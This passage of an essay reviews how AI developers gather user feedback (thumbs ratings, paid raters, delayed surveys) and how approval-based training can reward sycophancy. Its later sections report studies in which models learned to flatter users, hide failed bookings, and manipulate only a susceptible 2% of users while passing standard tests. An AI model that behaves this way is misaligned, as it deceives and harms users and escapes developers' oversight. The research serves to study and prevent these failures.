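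Some developers track whether users return instead of asking them for a judgement. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the training of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Changes in users' scores on a standard depression questionnaire would show more directly whether Ash helps, but the company can't collect enough answers because the questionnaire is a burden and people drop out. It therefore trains a model to predict from a finished conversation how likely the user is to return. It combines this prediction with other signals related to the user's welfare, which are meant to limit how the chatbot can raise the return rate. Return visits are a particularly awkward measure for a mental health chatbot because someone who has recovered may have no reason to come back.

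### Deliberating before judging

People can also reflect before they judge any answer. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask an assistant. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and somebody asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

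A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what an assistant should consider when it replies. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what they, or someone they admired, had paid attention to when making choices. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things worth attending to for their own sake, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants got a card.

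Participants then compared the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

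To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages, which gives more credit to an arrow from a value that ranks highly. A graph for the founder's question might have three values: encouraging people, giving them honest figures, and helping them find the weak point in their own plan. One arrow leads from encouragement to honest figures, and another from honest figures to finding the weak point. Counting incoming arrows would tie the last two values at one each. PageRank, with its usual settings, gives the three values scores of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47. Finding the weak point scores highest because it was judged wiser than a value that was already judged wiser than another.

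The researchers hoped this would give weight to experience without anyone appointing experts. They found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in them. As more participants' judgements came in, that value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging, though it concerns only one value on one question.

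Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position on the graph. These figures are good evidence that people accepted the process but weaker evidence that the values are wise, because participants gave the ratings soon after a pleasant chatbot had asked about their views. Another concern is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

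A moral graph contains no labels on answers, so someone still has to use it to produce them. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the top value for each situation and having raters or a language model score answers by how well they follow that value. They left training a model to future work. A rater applying the graph could be as hurried as one applying a company's guidelines, but with a value such as "help her find the weak point in her own plan", he at least knows what to look for.

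### Predicting what people would say on reflection

Interviewing everyone about everything would take too long, so the last method uses a language model to predict considered judgements. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes two studies of this method with 30 participants in total. Twenty-one judged whether a character picking apples in a simple grid world was behaving respectfully towards others. The other nine decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone.

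In the first study, each participant began by explaining their view of a few varied examples. The model guessed which features mattered to them, suggested others they might consider, and asked for a response. It then asked about the example it was least sure of, using the measure

$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - |p_{\text{respectful}} - p_{\text{disrespectful}}|$$

An example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the model would ask about the second. After the dialogue, the model predicted the participant's judgements of new examples from the transcript.

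These predictions were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar system that collected explanations but didn't discuss them, which suggests that discussing people's explanations improves predictions of their judgements. But participants labelled the 50 test examples after the dialogue, so part of the gain may come from the dialogue changing their views. If the model suggested that ownership of the orchard mattered and the participant agreed, a system that had seen the conversation would have an advantage in predicting her labels. None of these judgements had consequences for the participants, unlike the founder's lease.

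*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator that predicts how satisfied a particular user will be with a particular reply, using a compact memory of that user's past conversations. Its predictions matched people's own annotations more closely than those of general-purpose model judges, and researchers can use it to compare new assistants without collecting new feedback for each one. But the founder was satisfied with the praise for her plan, so even a perfect version of this evaluator would predict her thumbs-up rather than her later regret. To bring the prediction closer to a hindsight rating, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, use a language model to simulate what happens after the advice before the evaluator, which may also be a model, gives a rating.

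Model judges can also mistake advice that only sounds good for good advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to identify replies that might take over decisions users should make for themselves. It sometimes treated identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained against that judge could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

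Developers therefore have to check such predictions against people's actual considered judgements, and overall accuracy is a misleading test. Suppose users' quick and considered labels agree on 800 of 1,000 answers. A model that copies the quick label is right 80% of the time but has learned nothing about reflection. Another model might get 720 of those 800 right, plus 100 of the 200 on which people changed their minds. Its overall accuracy is only 82%, but it predicts half of the changes, whereas the first model predicts none. This test requires both kinds of label for the same answers, which BITE collects.

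### What the laboratories use

The developers' documents show that they rely on considered judgements by staff, experts and raters, but describe hardly any from users. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that its rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its Model Spec and liked by users, but it didn't say how it collects the judgements behind each one. Before a launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI who know the Model Spec well also spend a lot of time talking to the new version.

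Anthropic puts much of its own deliberation into *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave and describes its own role in training as crucial. According to Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, developers now often train on synthetic data generated from documents like this, though human feedback remains central. A constitution can take months of thought, but most of the people doing that thinking work for the company, and they don't live with the consequences of a user's decision, such as a founder's decision to sign a lease.

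Users' longer-term judgements are still mostly promised rather than collected. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but its August post doesn't explain how it would measure this. In the post, OpenAI says it cares whether people leave having done what they came for and whether they come back, but only the second is easy to observe. None of OpenAI's three posts from 2025 mentions asking users to re-rate an old answer, although the company may have started since. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues listed periodic check-ins with users and training on long-term outcomes as ideas worth investigating.

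Public deliberation is at a similar stage. OpenAI funded the moral graph study through a programme on democratic input. In April 2025, the company said it was "exploring" ways to use broader, democratic feedback to shape ChatGPT's default behaviour.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a check-in for long ChatGPT sessions. Users may see a pop-up asking whether it is a good time for a break. In the example OpenAI published, the two buttons were "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company presents the check-in as a way to help people control their time. It would make a poor survey because users who want to stop have no button for saying that the conversation didn't help.

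## Cost, coverage and bias of the two kinds of label

A company pays nobody when a user presses thumbs-up. It pays a rater for every judgement, and each delayed survey uses up some of its users' patience. The three methods compare roughly like this:

| | Thumbs ratings | Paid raters | Delayed surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per label | Almost nothing | About 10 cents to a dollar for a quick judgement, several dollars or more for a careful one | No fee, but users tire of questions |
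| Delay | Seconds | Minutes for one label, months for a large set | Days to years |
| Who responds | Users who choose to click | Nearly everyone the company hires | Often one or two people in a hundred |
| Topics | Whatever moves people to click | Whatever the company selects | In proportion to use, so few answers on rare topics |
| Privacy | The company keeps the conversation | A stranger reads it | The company keeps it and knows whose it is |

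### What a label costs

The cost of a judgement depends mostly on how long the rater spends on it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers studying hate speech paid crowd-workers $416 to label 5,000 TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents each. At £9 an hour plus the recruitment platform's fee, 8.3 cents covered about 19 seconds of work. At the same rate, a rater who spent twenty minutes checking the founder's meal-kit plan against rival firms' figures would cost about $5.30.

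Comparing two answers from an assistant usually takes longer than judging a comment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each comparison cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports ¥6.3 (about $0.90) per pair, which pays for three people to judge it. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an older estimate of $0.50 to $1 for a human label on one example.

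Human labels also cost more for longer texts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67 for a 304-word comparison, based on a commercial price of about 11 cents per 50 words. At that price, a 3,000-word conversation would cost $6.60 to judge. A language model could label the short comparison for about $0.06, which explains why developers are tempted to use one.

That estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and hiring experts. No developer appears to have published what it pays experts per judgement, so any figure is a guess. If a doctor charged $150 an hour and spent twenty minutes on an answer, the judgement would cost $50. A budget of $50,000 would then buy 1,000 expert judgements or about 75,000 of the 67-cent comparisons.

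Paid labels also take time to collect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. Han and colleagues trained their model of heart reactions on a million examples, which would have taken six to ten years to collect at the annotators' rate. A large company can hire more annotators, but it must also train them and check their work.

Delayed surveys are the slowest source of labels. If a company replaces its model every few weeks, an answer that arrives after a month may be about a model nobody uses any more. The developer can still learn from it what kind of advice people come to regret, but can't use it to decide whether to launch that version.

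### How many conversations get a label

Published figures for the share of messages that get a thumbs rating vary widely. Besides the hearts in Meta AI, they cover a chat tool used by Google's developers (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) and Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

| Assistant | Messages with a rating | Conversations with a rating |
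|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, hearts only | About 0.1% | – |
| Google's developer chat | 0.6% | 2% |
| BlenderBot, 2023 figures | 4.8% | 19% |
| BlenderBot, larger 2022 model | 7% | – |

BlenderBot may have the highest rates because visitors to a research demonstration see rating as part of what they came to do, while the developers at Google were trying to get work done. No comparable figure for ChatGPT or Claude appears to be public.

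A developer can get wider coverage by looking for satisfaction or annoyance in what users type next. In Google's tool this was possible for about 67% of conversations, since it only required a second message from the user. But most of those messages revealed little, with only about 0.2% extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive.

Response rates for surveys are no better. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) cites an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys, compared with 4.4% for postal surveys. At 0.75%, a developer would have to send about 133,000 invitations to get 1,000 answers. The framework also limits how many surveys each user receives, so a team that wants to ask about last month's advice has to compete with every other team that wants to survey the same users.

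Response rates can be much higher when people have a reason to answer. The follow-up rate was 39% among the BITE volunteers, who had signed up for a study of follow-ups.

Privacy also limits coverage. Anthropic removes the user's ID from conversations that users rate. This protects users but would make it hard to ask them later how the advice turned out, because a delayed survey requires the company to keep the link between the person and the conversation. A paid rater could judge the answer given to the founder better if he knew about her savings and her lease, but a stranger would then be reading about her finances.

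### Who chooses to click

An optional button collects ratings from people who notice it, care enough to press it and think it will do some good. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating. Of the 78 respondents who explained why they had never used ChatGPT's feedback features, about a third hadn't known the features existed. The sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users in general, and it leaned heavily towards people who give feedback, since 76% had used the thumbs buttons.

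Optional controls on social feeds, such as "see less like this", have the same problem. Most platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that only a few percent of their users use any control apart from following accounts. A control's design can affect how many people use it more than their preferences do. One platform increased participation up to tenfold with measures such as showing the control on every item. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

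Some people also use controls to affect what others see, for example by reporting a rival's posts. People could abuse an assistant's thumbs button in the same way if the assistant's maker trains on the ratings. A random survey is harder to manipulate because nobody can choose to receive it.

The mix of people who rate answers can also change over time. Suppose enthusiasts approve of 90% of the answers they rate, while people with technical problems approve of 50%. If each group gives half the ratings, overall approval is 70%. The company then fixes a common fault, and many of the people who used to complain about it stop rating answers. Enthusiasts now give three-quarters of the ratings, so overall approval rises to 80%, although neither group's approval rate has changed.

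Sharma, McCain and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they studied more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Signs that users were vulnerable became more common over the year. The researchers couldn't tell whether people were having a harder time, had become more willing to talk about it, or were different people from those who gave ratings earlier. They suggest that better models may make fewer basic errors for users to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings.

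Users can't correct a rating when they learn more, either. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's interface didn't let people change feedback they had submitted. The founder might regret her thumbs-up within a month, but it would stay in the dataset unchanged.

### Who answers a survey

Even when a company chooses users to survey at random, some are more likely to answer than others. If 2% of the users it asks reply, and 63% of those endorse their conversation, the company has endorsements from a little over 1% of everyone it asked. It doesn't know how the other 98% would have answered, so the survey's accuracy depends on how much the people who reply resemble the people who don't.

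People who rate a conversation may differ a great deal from those who don't. Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, studied more than 166,000 support chats between Samsung's customers and its human agents. Every chat ended with a request for a rating from one to five stars, and 16.2% of customers responded. Of those, 79.7% gave at least three stars. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict ratings from the chats, and used it to estimate that only 45.5% of the customers who hadn't responded would have given at least three stars.

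Combining the two groups gives about 51%, so the survey's figure would be nearly 29 points too high. But the network learned only from customers who had responded, and its mistakes may account for part of the gap. Customers who leave a chat in disgust may also write differently from those who stay to complain. Even so, the study gives a reason not to assume that the worst experiences produce the most ratings, since some unhappy customers leave without giving one.

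Companies can correct for some of this by weighting the answers, as Meta does for Reels. *USM*, which describes surveys at TikTok, uses a second model to predict each user's chance of answering, then weights each answer by one divided by that chance. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Keen users | Reluctant users |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of answering | 10% | 2% |
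| Answers | 50 | 10 |
| Satisfied answers | 40 | 4 |
| Weight per answer | 10 | 50 |

Of the 60 answers, 44 are favourable, or 73%. Weighting lowers this to (40 × 10 + 4 × 50) / (50 × 10 + 10 × 50), or 60%, which is correct if each group's answers represent the whole group. Weighting also makes the result noisier, because ten people now supply half the total weight. By the usual formula, the 60 weighted answers are as informative as about 33 unweighted ones.

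At TikTok, weighting improved the survey model most for people who rarely answer. For the quarter of users least likely to submit the satisfaction survey, the chance that the model scored a dissatisfied response above another one rose from 71% to 85.5%. This test could include only people who eventually answered. Weighting also relies on what the company can observe, and one of the most useful inputs was how many surveys a user had submitted before. If the founder ignores the question because her business has failed and she can't bear to think about it, the company can't learn that from her survey history.

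### What the question does to the answer

People who do respond may give different answers to questions that sound alike. Several workshop participants had often found that users answered "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from a question about whether it would anger other people. Researchers sometimes ask about other people because respondents find it easier to admit something about others than about themselves. The founder might deny that an assistant had misled her but readily agree that its answer could mislead other people. However, her answer about other people would be partly a guess.

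Cunningham and colleagues also report that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Most posts are at least "worth your time", so asking whether they are doesn't separate the somewhat worthwhile from the very worthwhile. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Because "good" is the second-lowest option, people who liked a video more than that have three options left. A developer asking users to rate an assistant's advice would need a similar scale, because most answers from a competent model are useful to some degree.

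People may also report what they think they ought to want. The founder might say she prefers blunt criticism because she thinks a serious businesswoman should, then stop using an assistant that provides it. Asking her later doesn't remove this pressure, and could increase it if she now feels foolish about the kitchen lease. The pressure probably varies with the subject, since the Twitter users described earlier had no trouble asking for tweets from their own political side.

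Others barely read the question, and *USM* acknowledges that some users may answer at random. If a tenth of respondents pick yes or no by chance and 60% of people would truly say yes, the survey result will be about 59%, which hardly matters. But random answers shrink every difference between two versions of an assistant by a tenth, and they add training examples from which a reward model can learn nothing.

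The company's choice of question can bias the results. Platforms at the workshop had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that an innocuous question can help justify a controversial change. They mention that former Facebook employees claimed the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers agreed with its measures of misinformation. An assistant's developer could also choose the wording that makes its latest model look best. Choosing the question before seeing any results would prevent that.

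### What raters bring with them

Hiring raters avoids most non-response, but it replaces the user's judgement with someone else's. *BlenderBot 3* reports that crowd-workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes in a test on BlenderBot conversations. Agreement may be higher on dislikes because anyone can recognise a nonsensical reply, while only the user knows whether a sensible reply was what they needed. The figures don't show who was right when users and crowd-workers disagreed. For example, a user may like a false answer that a crowd-worker correctly rejects.

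Raters' backgrounds can also affect their ratings. A rater in his twenties with no dependants may approve of advice to quit a job that a parent with a mortgage would find reckless. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that contributors to human feedback datasets, like the respondents in their own survey, have tended to be young and male. This matched reports in 2023 of who used ChatGPT, but raters who resemble an assistant's early users may not resemble its later ones.

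When a company hires only a few raters, their individual preferences can bias the labels. Suppose it hires 20 raters, and the rate at which they prefer the warmer of two answers varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The team's average preference for warmth will then typically be off by 10/√20, or about 2.2 percentage points, because of who was hired. Collecting another hundred thousand labels from the same 20 people doesn't reduce that error, but hiring more people does, unless they all come from the same narrow group.

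### Ten thousand thumbs against a thousand answers

Suppose users would endorse 60% of an assistant's conversations if they had time to reflect. The developer doesn't know this figure and estimates it in two ways. It collects 10,000 thumbs ratings, of which 75% are positive. It also sends a delayed survey to a random sample and gets 1,000 answers, but non-response bias makes the survey estimate 3 points too high on average.

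Each estimate has a random error, which shrinks as the number of labels grows, and a bias, which doesn't. For a percentage, the typical random error, or *standard error*, is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of positive labels and *n* is the number of labels. The total error combines the two:

$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{standard error}^2}$$

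| | Standard error | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 thumbs ratings | 0.4 points | 15 points | 15.0 points |
| 1,000,000 thumbs ratings | 0.04 points | 15 points | 15.0 points |
| 1,000 survey answers | 1.5 points | 3 points | 3.4 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many thumbs ratings leaves the total error unchanged to one decimal place. Even a dozen survey answers with the same 3-point bias would have a total error of about 14.5 points, slightly lower than that of a million thumbs ratings.

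A modest difference in how often users rate can produce a 15-point bias. Suppose 60% of users would endorse their conversation on reflection. If they rate twice as often as the other 40%, and everyone's rating matches their considered view, thumbs-ups make up (0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 75% of ratings. The figure could also be 75% if all users were equally likely to rate, but 15% of them approved at first and changed their minds later. The developer can't distinguish these cases using the ratings alone. Weighting might correct for the difference in how often users rate, but only a later question would reveal the changes of mind.

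The survey's 3-point bias is the most doubtful number in the example. If the people who answered differed from the rest as much as Samsung's customers seemed to, the survey would be off by nearly 29 points, and the thumbs-up ratings would be closer to the truth. A developer could check by paying a random group of people who ignored the survey to answer it, then comparing their answers with those of the original respondents.

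Thumbs ratings also have an advantage when comparing two versions of an assistant. If the ratings of both versions have the same 15-point bias, it cancels out. With 10,000 ratings for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so a real 2-point improvement would probably show up. With 1,000 survey answers for each, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the same improvement would be too small to distinguish from noise. But the bias cancels only if the new version doesn't change who clicks or how readily people approve of bad advice. A more flattering version would change at least the second.

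A thousand answers are enough to check an average, but far too few to train a model on everything people ask about. Spread evenly over 50 topics, they would give 20 answers per topic and a standard error of 11 points, so a topic on which users would endorse 60% of conversations could show 40% or 80%. In practice the spread would be uneven, and a topic that accounts for one conversation in 200 would get about five answers.

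A large company could collect more answers. For a standard error of 3 points in each of the 50 topics, it would need about 270 answers per topic, or roughly 13,300 in all. If 2% of people respond, it would have to invite about 670,000 users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so OpenAI would have to ask about one in 1,200 of them. It could also survey rare topics more heavily than common ones. Some platforms at the workshop similarly thought they might need extra survey data for subjects that their models predicted badly.

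The average for each topic isn't enough to train a reward model to score one answer above another. The 270 conversations about business plans would differ in length, tone, the quality of the plan and the user's luck, as well as in how candid the assistant was. Separating candour from luck would take many more examples, or pairs of answers to the same question. Collecting a million delayed survey answers at a 2% response rate would take 50 million invitations, and most of those people would have other surveys to answer too.

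Adding more labels doesn't always improve training much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding checked ones improved it steadily. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process guided by their work selected tens of millions more. The labels were comparisons between answers, not users' verdicts a month later, but the results give some reason to think that a small set of careful labels can make a much larger set of quick ones more useful.

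## Whether approval in the moment rewards sycophancy

A larger or better-balanced set of ratings won't reduce sycophancy if the raters prefer answers that agree with the user. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in a public Anthropic dataset. Its labels came from crowd-workers choosing between two replies, not from a thumbs button, so any bias towards agreement in them would be a problem for paid ratings too.

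### What raters' comparisons reward

The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers and used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Each *φ* is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each *α* is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of the pairs not used to estimate the weights, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

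Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

Raters' preferences for truth and for agreement conflict when the user is wrong. If a user misstates the capital of France, a rater who knows the right answer can reward the correction, and the preference for truth may outweigh the preference for agreement. Few raters know whether a meal-kit business will keep its customers, so the preference for agreement may largely decide how they rate an answer to its founder.

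Training can still amplify a preference this modest. If an agreeable answer wins 56% of comparisons with an otherwise equal one, the idealised training described earlier would raise how often an assistant gives it from 50% to 72% at *β* = 4 and to 87% at *β* = 8.

Results from real training were more mixed. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. When they sampled up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the assistant was less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. During reinforcement learning, however, it became more likely to accept the wrong poet and to slant its feedback on a text towards the user's opinion. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning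 began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

The researchers also tried adding an exchange to the start of each conversation given to the reward model, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The answers selected with this change were consistently less sycophantic than those selected without it. The same labels could therefore support a more honest ranking of answers, which suggests that the raters had rewarded honesty more clearly in some contexts than in others.

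### When raters can't tell who is right

Sharma and colleagues tested how often people choose a false but agreeable answer. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. For each one, they prepared three replies to a user who stated the misconception and asked for a comment: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

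The Claude 2 reward model scored the agreeable reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction was also short and unhelpful, which accounts for part of that gap. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time.

Five crowd-workers then compared the explained correction with the agreeable reply for each misconception. They couldn't search the internet, and they weren't the people who held the false belief. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This suggests that their mistakes came more from ignorance than from a preference for agreement, which would have led them to choose agreeable replies on the easy questions too. However, the difficulty levels came from Claude 2's own estimates of how likely each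 misconception was to be true, and the false replies on the hard questions may also have been better written.

Optimising replies against a reward model didn't eliminate sycophancy. The researchers told a model to write 4,096 sycophantic replies to each misconception and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies still went along with the user. A judge that always preferred truthful replies would have cut this to about 25%, so the 4,096 usually included a truthful reply that the reward model could have picked.

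### How a preference turns into a reward

According to the 2026 theory by Shapira and colleagues, when a user is mistaken, the reward model can learn to favour agreement or correction only from comparisons between an answer that agrees and one that corrects. Each such comparison has a log-odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the average log-odds is positive and the reward model fits the raters' choices well, agreeing answers will score higher on average, and gentle optimisation will make them more common.

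The average log-odds can favour correction even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons, because one strong rejection can offset many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, which gives log-odds of 0.41 for each. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is absurd and raters choose it 1% of the time, which gives −4.60. The average is about −0.09, so the reward leans slightly towards correction. This may not last, because once the assistant stops writing absurd answers, the remaining comparisons are those in which raters lean towards agreement.

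The effect also depends on how often the assistant flattered users before training. In the earlier example, training at *β* = 1 raised flattery from 50% of replies to 70%. If the assistant had initially flattered users in only 1% of replies, the same training would have raised the rate to 2.3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes, there is almost nothing for optimisation to amplify.

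Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, in which the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its level before training. In the two-answer example it would be 0.85, flattery's entire advantage. They have proved that this is the smallest change that works, but they haven't tested it in training. The correction requires a detector that can distinguish soft endorsement from neutrality and somebody to decide which beliefs are false. Deciding which beliefs are false is feasible for trivia questions but much harder for a business plan or a family quarrel.

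Reward models can pick up other biases from raters besides a preference for agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes that preference from shifts in ratings that depend on the rater's state while judging, which training could amplify in the same way. Checking whether answers match users' beliefs wouldn't reveal those shifts.

### Learning which users to flatter

Users' ratings carry a further risk because the assistant can often tell something about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, with KTO, the method described earlier that learns from answers labelled good or bad. After each round, they collected new conversations with the latest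 version, along with new ratings.

There were four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To hide the failure |
| Deciding whether to try something risky | Replies after a risk that had turned out pleasantly | To push users towards the risk |
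| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | To agree with even extreme opinions |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had behaved well in nearly all the conversations beforehand. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

The researchers then changed the first setting so that most users were sensible and only some would reward encouragement to do something harmful. The conversations hinted at each user's character. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them to do harmful things while giving the others appropriate advice. The result didn't depend on describing the susceptible users as gullible.

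A company could easily miss such a change. Suppose an assistant behaves badly with all of the susceptible 2% and nobody else, and their approval rises from 50% to 90% as a result. Overall approval goes up by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a small success in an A/B test. Williams and colleagues found that scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed even when every simulated user was susceptible, and when only 2% were, the difference from the original model disappeared.

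The first of the two main safeguards tested was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal-problem setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it could give a developer false confidence.

The second safeguard worked better. It used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. Harmful behaviour often fell, though no version tested was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. In the personal-problem and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through.

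All of these results come from users simulated by language models. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies, so the experiments can't show how many real people would do so. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with risky decisions was unrealistic, and say that repeating the work with real users would be expensive and might be unethical. They argue that the finding matters if even a small minority of real users give ratings like these. They seem right that such ratings would push an assistant toward harmful replies, but a real assistant would have to identify those users from messier clues and far fewer ratings.

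Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the assistant usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Williams and colleagues make an exception for raters who hold the conversation themselves, as when Anthropic's dataset was collected. So when Sharma and colleagues found that raters in that dataset rewarded answers matching the user's views, those views were often the rater's own. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, but the dataset can't test the conjecture because it has no matching labels from independent raters.

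### Advice about real quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report experiments with human participants on what they call social sycophancy, in which an assistant approves of the user's actions or character instead of agreeing with a factual claim. If a user says "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" flatters her even though it contradicts her.

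The researchers first measured how common this was in 11 models. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues explain that the models had to answer these posts with one of two verdicts, so a coin toss would have sided with the poster about half the time. The comparison on general requests for advice is therefore better evidence of a lean towards the user. The tests took place between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

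Three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, then tested the effects on people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone the forum's community had judged to be at fault in a quarrel. They read a reply that either approved of their actions or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the assistant to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

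Afterwards, participants rated several things on seven-point scales. Willingness to repair the relationship combined three items: apologising, doing something to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. The differences between approving and disapproving advice were:

| | First imagined quarrel study | Second imagined quarrel study | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
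| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving advice.

People nonetheless rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live conversations, the gap was about half a point out of seven, and participants also trusted the approving assistant more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A warmer writing style made no significant difference to their views of the quarrel. People who were told that the reply came from an AI thought less of it but were no less influenced by it.

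These results support the worry about thumbs ratings, with a qualification. The disapproving assistant in the live experiment criticized participants whatever they had done, so it wasn't an honest adviser. Some participants must have behaved reasonably, and they were right to rate it lower. The experiment also had no neutral assistant, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. It therefore shows that people rate approval above blanket criticism. A candid adviser who agreed with participants when they were right might have scored much closer to the approving assistant. The imagined quarrels are stronger evidence, because the community had judged the participant's side to be wrong and people still preferred to hear otherwise.

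### A mistake or a taste

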